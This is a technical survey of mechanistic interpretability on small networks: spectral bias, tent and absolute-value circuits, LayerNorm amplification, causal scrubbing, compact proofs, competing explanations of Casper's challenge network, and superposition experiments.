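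Gradient descent also tends to fit the smooth parts of a function first, an effect known as spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained ReLU networks with six layers of 256 neurons on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The networks learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. The weight matrices grew as the networks learned the higher frequencies. Random changes to the trained weights degraded the high frequencies most.

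A narrow tent has strong high-frequency components. With δ = 1/40, the component with 20 cycles per unit of p is still 40% as strong as the lowest-frequency ones. A network will therefore probably learn a broad hump around p = 0.5 first and narrow it later, counting near misses as balanced in the meantime. The hump may also stay too wide. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a study of neural networks in physics, reports that the high-frequency error is often still noticeable after the loss has stopped falling.

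The effect has some formal backing. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites two 2019 proofs for very wide two-layer networks with evenly distributed inputs, and later extensions to unevenly distributed inputs. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured the effect in image classifiers. Changes that improved accuracy on one standard image set tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. This is reasonable for a classifier, because its output needs to change steeply between classes.

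### Small gaps and noisy inputs

Large weights do not help when the input is noisy, because a steeper function enlarges the error and the gap between a balanced string and a near miss equally. A tent for n brackets has slope n, so an error of e in p changes its output by ne. Suppose the rest of the residual stream adds random errors to p with a standard deviation of 0.005. For n = 40, the midpoint between a balanced string and a near miss is 0.0125 from each, or 2.5 standard deviations, so about 0.6% of near misses fall on the wrong side. For n = 80, the midpoint is 1.25 standard deviations away, and about 11% do.

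*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a transformer that has the shrinking gap. It solves PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Uniform attention gives each position the fraction k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the length including a special start token. Each position i also holds i/n and 1/n. Three neurons then form the tent ReLU((k − i + 1)/n) − 2ReLU((k − i)/n) + ReLU((k − i − 1)/n).

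The height of this tent is 1/n instead of 1. Because the neurons receive 1/n from the stream, their kinks move closer together as the string grows, while the weights stay the same. The total slope change is 4 at every length, whereas a tent of full height would need 4n. However, the lower height makes the signal weak. A second attention layer determines whether position k is odd or even, and for even n the final logit is at most 2/n² in size. For n = 40 that bound is 0.00125, so the right answer gets a probability of at most 0.5003. Chiang and Cholak's implementation was correct on every string they tried, with lengths up to 1,000, but the probability it assigned to the right answer approached 0.5 as the strings grew.

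### LayerNorm as an amplifier

LayerNorm can amplify such a faint signal. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that cancels everything in the stream except the logit s and −s. LayerNorm divides this vector by its standard deviation, so however small s was, it becomes ±√(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. The output layer can then make the answer as confident as desired.

In practice LayerNorm divides by √(variance + ε), where a small ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 10⁻⁵, LayerNorm can enlarge a vector by at most a factor of 316. With d = 16, the logit then grows from 0.00125 to 0.39, instead of the 2.83 it would reach without ε, and it shrinks again for longer strings. LayerNorm also enlarges everything in the vector by the same factor, so it cannot separate the signal from noise. It helps here only because the added layer has removed everything except the signal.

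Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their construction, under many settings, but none learned PARITY. When they varied one of the weights that help compute k/n in the exact solution, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would be very unlikely to recover the weight's original value.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty in terms of sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For PARITY, flipping any bit changes the answer. They prove that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only if it has large weights or its LayerNorm greatly amplifies its input, and that on long inputs, tiny random changes to the weights then alter the output substantially. They also trained transformers on one input length at a time, from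 4 to 30, and discarded the runs that failed. The PARITY models were more fragile at longer lengths, while models for three less sensitive functions were far more robust, and their robustness changed little with length.

In runs on 25-bit strings, the loss fell suddenly just as this fragility rose sharply. Weight decay then reduced the weights, and the LayerNorm factor grew exponentially to compensate. A network can thus compute a sharp function with modest weights, and someone who looked for steep slopes only in W_in and W_out would underestimate how sharp the function is.

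Checking for balance is less sensitive to single changes, on average, than PARITY. In a random string of 40 brackets, an average of about 10 single changes would alter the answer to "Is p exactly 0.5?", compared with 40 for PARITY. But if the string is balanced, changing any bracket alters the answer. Hahn and Rofin discuss a similar function, MAJORITY, which tests whether more than half the bits are 1. For fixed weights, their bound implies that the LayerNorm factor on nearly balanced strings of length n grows at least like n^(1/4). This minimum doubles when the string becomes 16 times as long. The same argument applies to the balance test.

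### GELU and gated units

With GELU neurons, the corner itself has a price. The two-neuron absolute value becomes

GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

where Φ(x) is the probability by which GELU multiplies x. The sum is 0.68 at x = 1 and 2.99 at x = 3, so it is nearly exact for large inputs and too low for small ones. At x = 0.1 it is only 0.008. Multiplying the input weights by 3 and dividing the output weights by 3 restores most of the corner, as the tent for whole numbers shows:

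| d | ReLU tent | GELU tent | GELU tent with inputs × 3, outputs ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.001 |

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the function unchanged, so the weights can take whatever balance minimizes the sum of their squares. GELU needs large input weights to make sharp corners. When it approximates the absolute value with input weights of size c and output weights of size 1/c, the sum of squared weights per neuron is c² + 1/c², which is 2 for c = 1 and 9.1 for c = 3. This fits the remark in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* that smooth activations give smoother outputs, while ReLU's kinks weaken the spectral bias.

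Gated units change the calculation further. A SwiGLU unit computes SiLU(a)·b from its two projections a and b, with SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e^(−a)). If b is constant, the unit is another smooth version of ReLU, and SiLU(x) + SiLU(−x) is 0.46 at x = 1 and 2.72 at x = 3. If both projections read x, two units give

SiLU(x)·x + SiLU(−x)·(−x) = x²

exactly. A square has no corner, and its slope changes without limit as x grows, so Savarese and colleagues' formula would assign it an infinite cost even though two gated units compute it with small weights. It can serve as an equality score in place of |x|, but it is poor at close distinctions: a gap of 1/40 becomes 1/1,600.

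### Predicting errors and predicting circuits

The arithmetic implies that errors should cluster at near misses, become more common with length, and appear as low confidence before they appear as wrong answers. The width of a learned tent should also depend more on the training data than on the task. If every unbalanced training string has a share of open brackets at least 0.1 away from 0.5, a tent with δ = 0.1 fits the data perfectly. The absolute changes in its slope sum to 40, compared with 160 for δ = 0.025, but it gives 0.75 for a string with 21 open brackets out of 40. A network trained on few near misses may therefore fail on them even if it scores perfectly on test data similar to its training set.

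It is much harder to predict which circuit a particular run produces. The fit with the lowest weight penalty is often not unique, since a slope that changes gradually in one direction incurs no more penalty than one that changes by the same amount at a single kink. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with slight weight decay. Both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 but computed different functions.

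The starting weights also matter. *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager et al., 2019) found that the same kind of network learns either smooth cubic curves or straight pieces with kinks near the data points, depending on how large the initial weights are in each layer. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) explains that in the smooth case, the kinks hardly move during training and the slope changes are spread over many neurons. A tent learned this way would be a rounded hump produced by many neurons, not by an identifiable group of three.

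Predictions about what transformers can learn at all have also been wrong. The theory in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) implies that they should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit of a string, but in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical string lengths.

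## How a claimed circuit is found and checked

Different sets of neurons can produce the same curve, so researchers cannot identify a network's circuit from the shape of its output and have to examine its internals. They usually start from a direction in the residual stream, work out a formula for a group of neurons, and then try to disprove the formula with increasingly strict tests.

### From a direction to a formula

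Suppose the quantity is the share p of opening brackets. To find its direction, you run the network on a few thousand strings, record the stream just before the MLP layer, and fit a linear function, called a probe, that predicts p from the stream. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes detect correlations, not causal variables, so a good fit does not show that the neurons use p.

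The probe's direction is also not always the right one for changing p. Suppose the stream is p·u + q·v, where q is another quantity, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The probe that returns exactly p is r = (1, −0.75), since r · u = 1 and r · v = 0. Adding r to the stream raises p by 1.56 but lowers q by 0.94, while adding u raises p by 1 and leaves q unchanged. In a small network, u can be computed directly from the weights by passing the embeddings of "(" and ")" through the attention layer and subtracting one result from the other.

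The next step is a sweep, which adds different multiples of u to the stream on a real input and plots every neuron's response. Without LayerNorm, each pre-activation is a straight line and each ReLU output is a hinge. Plotting a neuron's output against p on real inputs then shows how far the rest of the stream moves the hinge's kink. Sweeps are only reliable within the range of values that real inputs produce.

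The sweep gives the position of each neuron's kink. The neuron's effect on the answer is the dot product of its output weights, o_k, with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. Calculating this effect often shortens the list of neurons a lot. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Only 35 of the 512 neurons in the second MLP layer had a non-negligible weight on the "satisfiable" logit, and one of those was barely active.

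Suppose that six neurons remain in the bracket network (the numbers are invented):

| Kink | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| 0.474 | 18 |
| 0.476 | 22 |
| 0.499 | −45 |
| 0.501 | −35 |
| 0.524 | 21 |
| 0.526 | 19 |

The neurons' slope changes add up to 40 near p = 0.475, −80 near 0.5 and 40 near 0.525, which matches the tent for strings of 40 brackets. There are two neurons at each kink, and the six together output 0.951 at p = 0.5, where the tent outputs 1.

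### Removing neurons and replacing them

Ablating the named neurons tests whether they are necessary, while ablating all the others tests whether the named ones are sufficient. Both tests are useful because a layer may contain two copies of a tent, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Neither removing one copy nor keeping only that copy would then change the answer, so either test alone would be misleading.

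The result also depends on what replaces the activations. If you set the two middle neurons of the tent to zero, the remaining four output 40 at p = 1, so the network classifies a string of opening brackets as balanced with high confidence. This shows that the two neurons cancelled output from the other four, but not that they formed the peak of a tent. Another common choice is to replace the activations with their average.

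Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues against both methods because they can put the network into states that never occur on real inputs and affect its performance unpredictably. The post recommends resampling, which replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The neuron still takes values in its usual range, but they carry no information about the current input.

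Ablation can show that the real activations of some neurons are enough to produce the behavior, but it doesn't test a formula for what those neurons compute. To test the formula, you have to compute p from the string, calculate the tent T(p), and write the result into the residual stream in place of the neurons' real output. If the fitted tent is too wide, the network will make mistakes on near misses.

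A claimed circuit should be compared with the original network's outputs, including its errors. If a network gets 1% of strings wrong, substituting a perfect balance test would raise its accuracy, even though the network doesn't compute that test. Logits are more informative than labels for this comparison because two quite different formulas can agree on every label.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed interpretation, and a map that links each step of the interpretation to a part of the network.

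Take a network that decides whether two numbers a and b are equal. The hypothesis is that the MLP layer receives the difference d = a − b, that it outputs a flag for d = 0, and that nothing else affects the answer. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input, such as (50, 46). Its correct label is "unequal".
2. For the MLP's output, draw a random input with the same flag, such as (3, 90).
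3. For the MLP's input, draw a random input with the same difference as (3, 90), such as (10, 97), and run the MLP on the value of d from that input.
4. For everything that should be irrelevant to a given step, use the activations from a random input, such as (7, 31).
5. Compute the network's output from these pieces and measure the loss against the label of the reference input.
6. Repeat this many times and average the losses.

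If the hypothesis is right, all these swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged. Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so its test is harder to pass. The team's hypotheses about a bracket classifier scored between 72% and 88%. A simple hypothesis about induction heads, which are attention heads that help continue repeated sequences, scored 35%. Adding more pathways to the hypothesis raised the score to 86%.

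However, a wrong hypothesis can pass this test perfectly. Suppose the MLP in the equality example computes the score z = 10(1/2 − |d|) instead of a flag. The pair (50, 46) has a score of −35, and (3, 90) has −865. Scrubbing swaps scores only among unequal pairs or among equal pairs, so if nothing else contributes to the logits, the average loss stays exactly the same. The test therefore cannot distinguish a tent from an absolute value, although comparing the logits for individual inputs can.

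In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose workings they already knew. The method recognised correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but some wrong hypotheses also passed. The main reason they found was cancellation, where swapping activations improves the output on some inputs and worsens it on others, so the average hides both changes.

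Causal scrubbing is also harder to apply to continuous features, because it only swaps inputs that have exactly the same value. A share of 21/40 open brackets can only occur in strings whose length is a multiple of 40, so a varied dataset may contain few inputs to swap. You could round the shares to the nearest 0.1, but then a balanced string and one with 21 open brackets out of 40 would count as equivalent, and rounding would distort the results most where the function is sharp. Redwood Research experimented with a version that allows approximate matches, but had not settled how it should work.

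The method also can't distinguish between features that always vary together in the data. If every string has 40 brackets, the number of open brackets is always 40 times the proportion of open brackets, so a hypothesis about one scores the same as a hypothesis about the other. Testing on strings of different lengths would separate them.

Scrubbing tests a circuit only on the inputs in the dataset, so it cannot distinguish a wide tent from a narrow one unless the dataset includes near misses. Ablation and substitution have the same limitation, so a good test set should include near misses and lengths absent from training.

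In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, one of the method's developers called its score by far the most reasonable one available. But he thought its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He also thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

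### Proofs that cover every input

When a layer reads a single quantity, we can easily check its error over the whole range instead of only at sampled values. The six-neuron function and the tent are both piecewise linear, so their difference is too, and it must be largest at a kink or at an end of the range. We therefore only need to check eleven points: the six neuron kinks, the three tent kinks, p = 0 and p = 1. The largest error is 0.049, at p = 0.5, so the error is at most 0.049 for every p between 0 and 1, including shares that never appeared in the data.

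The guarantee gets much weaker when the rest of the stream also affects the neurons. Suppose it can shift each kink by up to 0.005 in either direction. The absolute slope changes add up to 160, so in the worst case, where the resulting errors all have the same sign, the output is off by a further 0.8. If the shifts had random signs, the typical error would be at most about 0.35. A proof has to cover the worst case unless someone can explain why the errors partly cancel.

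Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem with real networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. One way to prove a bound on a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the network.

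Understanding how a network works makes shorter proofs about it possible. In the network Gross and colleagues studied, the attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Separating the network into its different paths let them check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and assume the worst possible order. They describe a proof as a worst-case ablation, in which every unexplained part takes whatever value does the most harm.

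| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof with more simplifications | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The 70.2% is a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This explanation leaves too much open to prove a higher one, but the network may fail on fewer than 30% of inputs. The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, proofs of the same length gave better bounds when the simplification was closer to the real network.

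The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. Simplifying several matrices separately and assuming the worst about how their errors combined made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. These networks also had no MLP layers, although a proof discussed later does handle the MLP layer in a modular-addition network.

### One network, two explanations

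These methods have been applied to a network whose workings nobody knew beforehand. It comes from the second of two puzzles that Casper set in February 2023 and reviews in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He trained a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons to label pairs of numbers, x and y, as 0 or 1. Both numbers range from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 pairs. The network trained on about half of them and labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly, with about 180 errors.

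The puzzle was to recover the hidden labelling program and explain the network. Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, reprints the program. It computes a score as follows:

- Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
- Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
- Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- If y < 133 − x and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 1 if the final score is at least 0. In a grid of the pairs with one row for each x, the label changes at most twice along any row. In row 30, the label is 0 up to y = 20 and 1 from y = 21. In row 16, it is 1 only from y = 2 to y = 48. Each row is therefore a threshold test, an interval test, the reverse of an interval test, or constant, with cutoffs that vary by row.

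Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn first fixed each head's attention weights at their average over all pairs. The simplified network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly. With fixed attention, the residual stream at the final position is the sum of a constant, a vector that depends only on x, and a vector that depends only on y. They found two directions in this stream that nearly determine the label. The stream's coordinate along each direction is A(x) + B(y), where the network learns the values of A and B separately for each number. The label is 1 when both coordinates are beyond their thresholds. On this account, the network has memorised two filters, and the MLP computes their AND.

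They tested the account with causal scrubbing, swapping activations in the 128-dimensional stream of the full network:

| Swaps | Score |
|---|---|
| All but two directions | 97.1% |
| All but three directions | 99.3% |
| All but two directions, plus values on the same side of each threshold | 94.1% |
| All swaps that the AND hypothesis allows | 94.1% |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe the score first as agreement with the original network's labels and later as accuracy on the true labels, with an expected maximum of 98.6%. The 99.3% fits the first description better. If that description is right, the full hypothesis gets about 750 pairs wrong, roughly four times as many as the network itself. The drop from 97.1% to 94.1% comes from treating each filter as on or off, not from the AND, since the final row is no worse than the one above it. A filter's exact value still matters near a threshold,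 so the learned AND is less sharp than the textbook version.

The researchers also added random vectors to the residual stream. Their thresholds predicted the network's new labels well when the added vectors were small but not when they were large, as we would expect if the MLP behaves like an AND only within the range it was trained on.

Casper accepted the solution with some reservations, because it explained how the network worked but did not recover the program. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network had never learned the program, so analysis could not recover it.

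**Neurons with a cutoff in each row.** Goldstein instead multiplied each individual neuron's output by its effect on the label and plotted the result for all pairs. Most of the influential neurons fell into four families: those that push a whole row towards 1, the right part of a row towards 1, the left part towards 0, or the right part towards 0. For example, if Y is the second number, one neuron could compute roughly ReLU(Y − 20.5) in row 30 and another ReLU(20.5 − Y).

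A single neuron can have a different cutoff in each row because part of its pre-activation depends on x and acts like a bias, moving the kink. In one neuron that pushes the right side of certain rows towards 0, the x part roughly increases with x and the y part roughly increases with y. Their sum stays nearly constant along x + y = 133, which is one of the program's boundaries. Goldstein warned that he might have been overfitting in finding this match.

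These neurons do not form ramps, because their outputs keep growing with distance from the cutoff. In row 16, the network could combine a constant push r towards 1 with two such neurons:

r − a·ReLU(1.5 − y) − a·ReLU(y − 48.5)

If a is more than 2r, this is positive from y = 2 to y = 48 and negative elsewhere. It has two kinks, while a full interval test has four. As with the absolute-value score for equality, the simpler version is enough because the result goes directly to the output.

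To test the idea, Goldstein chose one neuron from each family and set the other 1,020 to zero, along with the direct contribution of the residual stream. The four neurons alone matched the full network's labels on 98.7% of pairs. However, he chose the neurons after looking at the same data, and there are over 45 billion ways to choose four neurons out of 1,024. Because the test used the neurons' real activations, it shows that the four neurons are nearly sufficient, but not that they compute the formula above. Goldstein said that he had not validated his hypotheses independently and could not be certain that the explanation was even partially correct.

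Goldstein also checked his explanation by building a network from it by hand. The network has a 30-dimensional stream, two attention heads and 26 MLP neurons, and it labels every pair correctly. While building it, he found that his explanation had left out a necessary distinction between coloured stretches that run to the edge of the grid and those that end at another cutoff. Writing an explanation out as weights is a good way to find such gaps, but it only shows that a network could work this way.

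His comparison of the two networks gave mixed evidence. A linear probe on the stream after attention predicted 85.2% of the original network's labels but only 75.5% of the hand-built network's. When he changed the hand-built network so that all its comparisons subtracted the numbers in the same order, the second figure rose to 84.0%. He made this change after seeing the mismatch, so the closer agreement is weak evidence for his explanation, and he ended up slightly less confident in it.

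The explanations disagree about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected its variation to be mostly noise. Goldstein found that holding all the attention heads fixed gives 92.9% agreement with the original network, but leaving one head free raises this to 97.1%. That head appears to carry information about y.

In the MLP, however, the two accounts may largely describe the same thing at different levels, with the filters describing what the layer computes and the neurons describing how. If B(y) rises steadily with y, then "A(x) + B(y) is above a threshold" means the same as "y is above a cutoff that depends on x". If the other filter falls as y grows, the AND of the two is an interval in y. The formula for row 16 is also an AND, because it is positive only if neither of the two neurons suppresses it.

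The accounts differ on rows where the 0s are in the middle. Casper's program labels row 38 as 1 up to y = 52, 0 from 53 to 60, and 1 again from 61. An AND of two filters that each rise or fall steadily cannot produce this pattern, because each filter would accept an unbroken stretch of the row, and the overlap of two unbroken stretches has no gap. Goldstein's explanation handles such rows with the neurons that push the right part towards 1.

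A good experiment would therefore plot both filters along rows like this one, and then resample the neurons that push the right part towards 1. Two filters are not enough if the network labels the rows correctly, the filters rise and fall steadily, and the resampling removes the second stretch of 1s. The higher scrubbing score with three directions is some evidence for this. Substituting fitted formulas for Goldstein's four neurons would also show whether the cutoffs, rather than some other detail of the activations, produce the labels.

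Casper also asked why the network learned the irregular horizontal stripes well, while its errors cluster where the boundaries curve. Neither explanation fully answers this. Goldstein suspected that the network had not learned to represent y as a smoothly increasing quantity. When he added noise to y in his hand-built network, errors appeared near the boundaries, but he thought they only partly resembled the original errors.

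The choice of training data may partly explain the errors. The network's accuracy was 99.7% on the pairs it trained on and 97.5% on the rest, so about 160 of its 180 errors are on unseen pairs. Each row has about 56 training pairs, which is plenty to learn its general pattern, but the exact cutoff depends on the few pairs next to it, and on average two of those are missing from the training set. Neighbouring rows can fill the gap along a straight boundary, where the cutoff moves by the same amount from one row to the next, but they are less help on a curve, where that amount changes. Training the network again on a different half of the pairs would test this conjecture, because the errors should move to the newly missing pairs if it is right.

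### What a valid interpretation has to satisfy

The two explanations of Casper's network make similar predictions about labels but different ones about neurons, so a test that looks only at labels has little chance of separating them. Palumbo and colleagues propose a set of requirements that covers both. The analyst has to supply the interpretation as a series of steps, together with translations in both directions between its simple values and the network's activations. Four conditions must then hold on nearly all inputs:

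- **Prefix equivalence:** Running the interpretation from the start up to any step gives the same state as the network, after translation.
- **Component equivalence:** Each step also gives the right state when it starts from the network's real state at the previous step.
- **Prefix replaceability:** Replacing the network's early steps with the interpretation's steps does not change the final output.
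- **Component replaceability:** Replacing any single step does not change the output either.

Checking each step separately is not enough, because small errors can build up from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues criticise causal scrubbing for comparing outputs without directly checking the states inside the network.

One network decides whether formulas with five variables and ten clauses are satisfiable. There are 32 ways to assign true or false to five variables, and 34 of the network's neurons appear to respond to different groups of these assignments. In the simplest interpretation, each neuron turns on if the formula is true under at least one assignment in its group. A more complicated interpretation uses decision trees, which also allow some assignments to turn a neuron off.

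| Interpretation | Wrong about the neurons | Wrong about the output after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

Palumbo and colleagues count the neurons as wrong if the interpretation mispredicts any of the 34, and all the figures are upper confidence limits. The simple lists predict the output better but the neurons worse. This is probably because the last layer works roughly like an OR, so one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable" and a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the output. Anyone who only substituted the formulas and checked the answers would have preferred the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately.

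For the substitution, Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.5, but they inserted a value of 2 for each active neuron. Without this amplification, the error rates rose to 13.5% for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. The interpretations describe which neurons are on more accurately than how strongly they fire.

For continuous quantities, the requirements depend on when two states count as the same. The invented six-neuron circuit outputs 0.951 where the tent outputs 1, which matches to one decimal place but not to two. Palumbo and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested an existing explanation of a network for modular addition. The explanation failed on essentially every input when they rounded the values at an intermediate step to one decimal place, but it matched perfectly when they treated states as equal if they had the same effect on everything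 downstream. The second rule ignores harmless variation but, as they acknowledge, also weakens the check on the network's internal states.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) use causal abstraction to relate a network to a simpler explanation of it. An intervention on the network should have the same effect as the matching intervention on the explanation. They describe ablation, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods in these terms, and allow an explanation to be faithful to a degree. This makes it easier to see what the tests have in common, but an analyst still has to choose the interventions and the inputs.

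### A formal critique from 2026

Researchers often study an MLP layer in a large language model by training a wider network with few active units, such as a transcoder, to imitate it. They then interpret that network's units instead of the MLP neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) objects that developers usually test these networks only on ordinary text.

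Ladner and Althoff paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active units before and after. In a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs GPT-2's residual stream, replacing one word with a synonym could change over half of the top 20 in the worst layer. After a complete rephrasing, only about two of the original 20 remained. GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, and 16 or 17 of their top 20 remained in the worst layer after one word was replaced with a synonym.

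One way to get a guarantee is to connect the original layer and its stand-in in parallel, subtract one output from the other, and use verification software to bound the largest possible difference over a region of inputs. This is a high-dimensional counterpart of checking the tent at eleven points. For GPT-2, the difference grew in later layers. Cautious bounds don't fully explain this growth, because attacks that searched for inputs with large differences also found larger ones there.

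Training the stand-in to keep the worst-case difference small reduced the bound by about 90% for one GPT-2 autoencoder. Even then, the method could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 units that they would stay in the top 20 under paraphrase. Some of this instability probably comes from the language model, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions. A faithful stand-in should change when the model does, so unstable units don't prove that an explanation is bad.

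Each guarantee also covers only one layer, on regions that Ladner and Althoff built from sampled paraphrases. They could not yet combine these guarantees into one for a whole model. They point out that a replacement for a layer can imitate it closely and still have no unit for a feature that matters.

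## Networks trained to compute absolute values, and attempts to read them back

An explanation of a network is easiest to judge when the right answer is already known, so several experiments have used the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons compute exactly. The networks in this section are small MLPs with artificial inputs and no attention layers, but they do roughly what a transformer's MLP layer does at a single position. The experiments show what training produces when there are too few neurons to give each absolute value its own pair, and whether interpretability tools recover a mechanism that the researchers already know.

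### Enough neurons, and too few

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, trained networks of the form

h = ReLU(W₁x),  y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

to output the absolute value of every entry of x. Each entry, or feature, is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with a larger weight on the more important features. There is no residual path, so the one-neuron version is not available.

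With three features and six neurons, training found the textbook two-neuron circuit for every feature.

A larger version had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. When the features were often nonzero, each neuron responded to a single feature. When they were nearly always zero, each neuron responded to several, and the network approximated more than 20 absolute values. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. Many neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on a few others. Their strongest activations nearly all came from that one feature, but their weak activations could come from any of several, so someone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss the other features.

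The experiment provides little evidence about how useful the sharing is. The importance of feature i was 0.8^i, so the top 20 features accounted for 98.8% of the total importance, and a network could have ignored the other 80 with very little effect on its loss. Losses at different sparsity levels also aren't comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) instead varied the number of neurons in networks with six inputs. A network with twelve neurons made no errors on any combination of −1, 0 and 1, and the loss grew as the number of neurons fell.

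### What sharing a neuron costs

Suppose one neuron handles both positive values of a and negative values of b. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(a − b) and adds the result to the outputs for both |a| and |b|. If a = 1 and b = 0, the output for |b| is then 1 instead of 0. The same error occurs in the output for |a| if a = 0 and b = −1.

The Anthropic researchers found a lopsided arrangement in one of their networks, which they called asymmetric superposition. In their example, a neuron with input weights of 2 and −1/2 computes h = ReLU(2a − b/2). Its output weights of 1/2 and 2 send h/2 to the output for |a| and 2h to the output for |b|. A positive a therefore adds an unwanted 4a to the output for |b|, while a negative b adds only |b|/4 to the output for |a|. Another neuron suppresses the output for |b| whenever a is positive. In the table, this neuron is ReLU(a) with an output weight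 of −5, which I chose for illustration. Any weight below −4 would do much the same.

| a | b | h | Output for \|a\| | Output for \|b\| | Output for \|b\| with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |

In the top row, the suppression overshoots to −1, but the final ReLU changes this to the correct value of 0. In the bottom row, the suppression removes a value that should be 1. If each input is nonzero in 1% of samples, both are nonzero in one sample in 10,000, so this mistake has little effect overall.

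If the network only had to compute these two functions, the arrangement would save no neurons, because two neurons could compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(−b) separately. It is useful only if the suppressing neuron also helps compute other functions. The researchers also could not explain every weight in their network.

Such leaks would affect a sharp test more than the average error suggests. Suppose |a| is the distance between two whole numbers, and a later layer classifies them as equal if the value it receives for |a| is below 1/2. A leak of 0.25 doesn't change the result, but b = −3 leaks 0.75, which causes the layer to classify two equal numbers as different.

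### More functions than neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed theoretically that neurons can be shared much more extensively. Their task, universal AND, has m inputs that are each 0 or 1, with at most s of them equal to 1 at once. The network has to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. For 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair.

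In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are 1. To read out the AND of inputs k and l, you average the neurons that read both. Suppose 20 neurons do, and one of them also reads input q. If only k and l are 1, all 20 neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If only k and q are 1, a single neuron outputs 1, so the average is 0.05 instead of the correct value, 0.

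For a fixed s and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs share dimensions, the number grows roughly as √m. Circuits with many layers need a width of about m^(2/3), because errors build up and every other layer has to push the values back towards 0 and 1, much as a ramp does.

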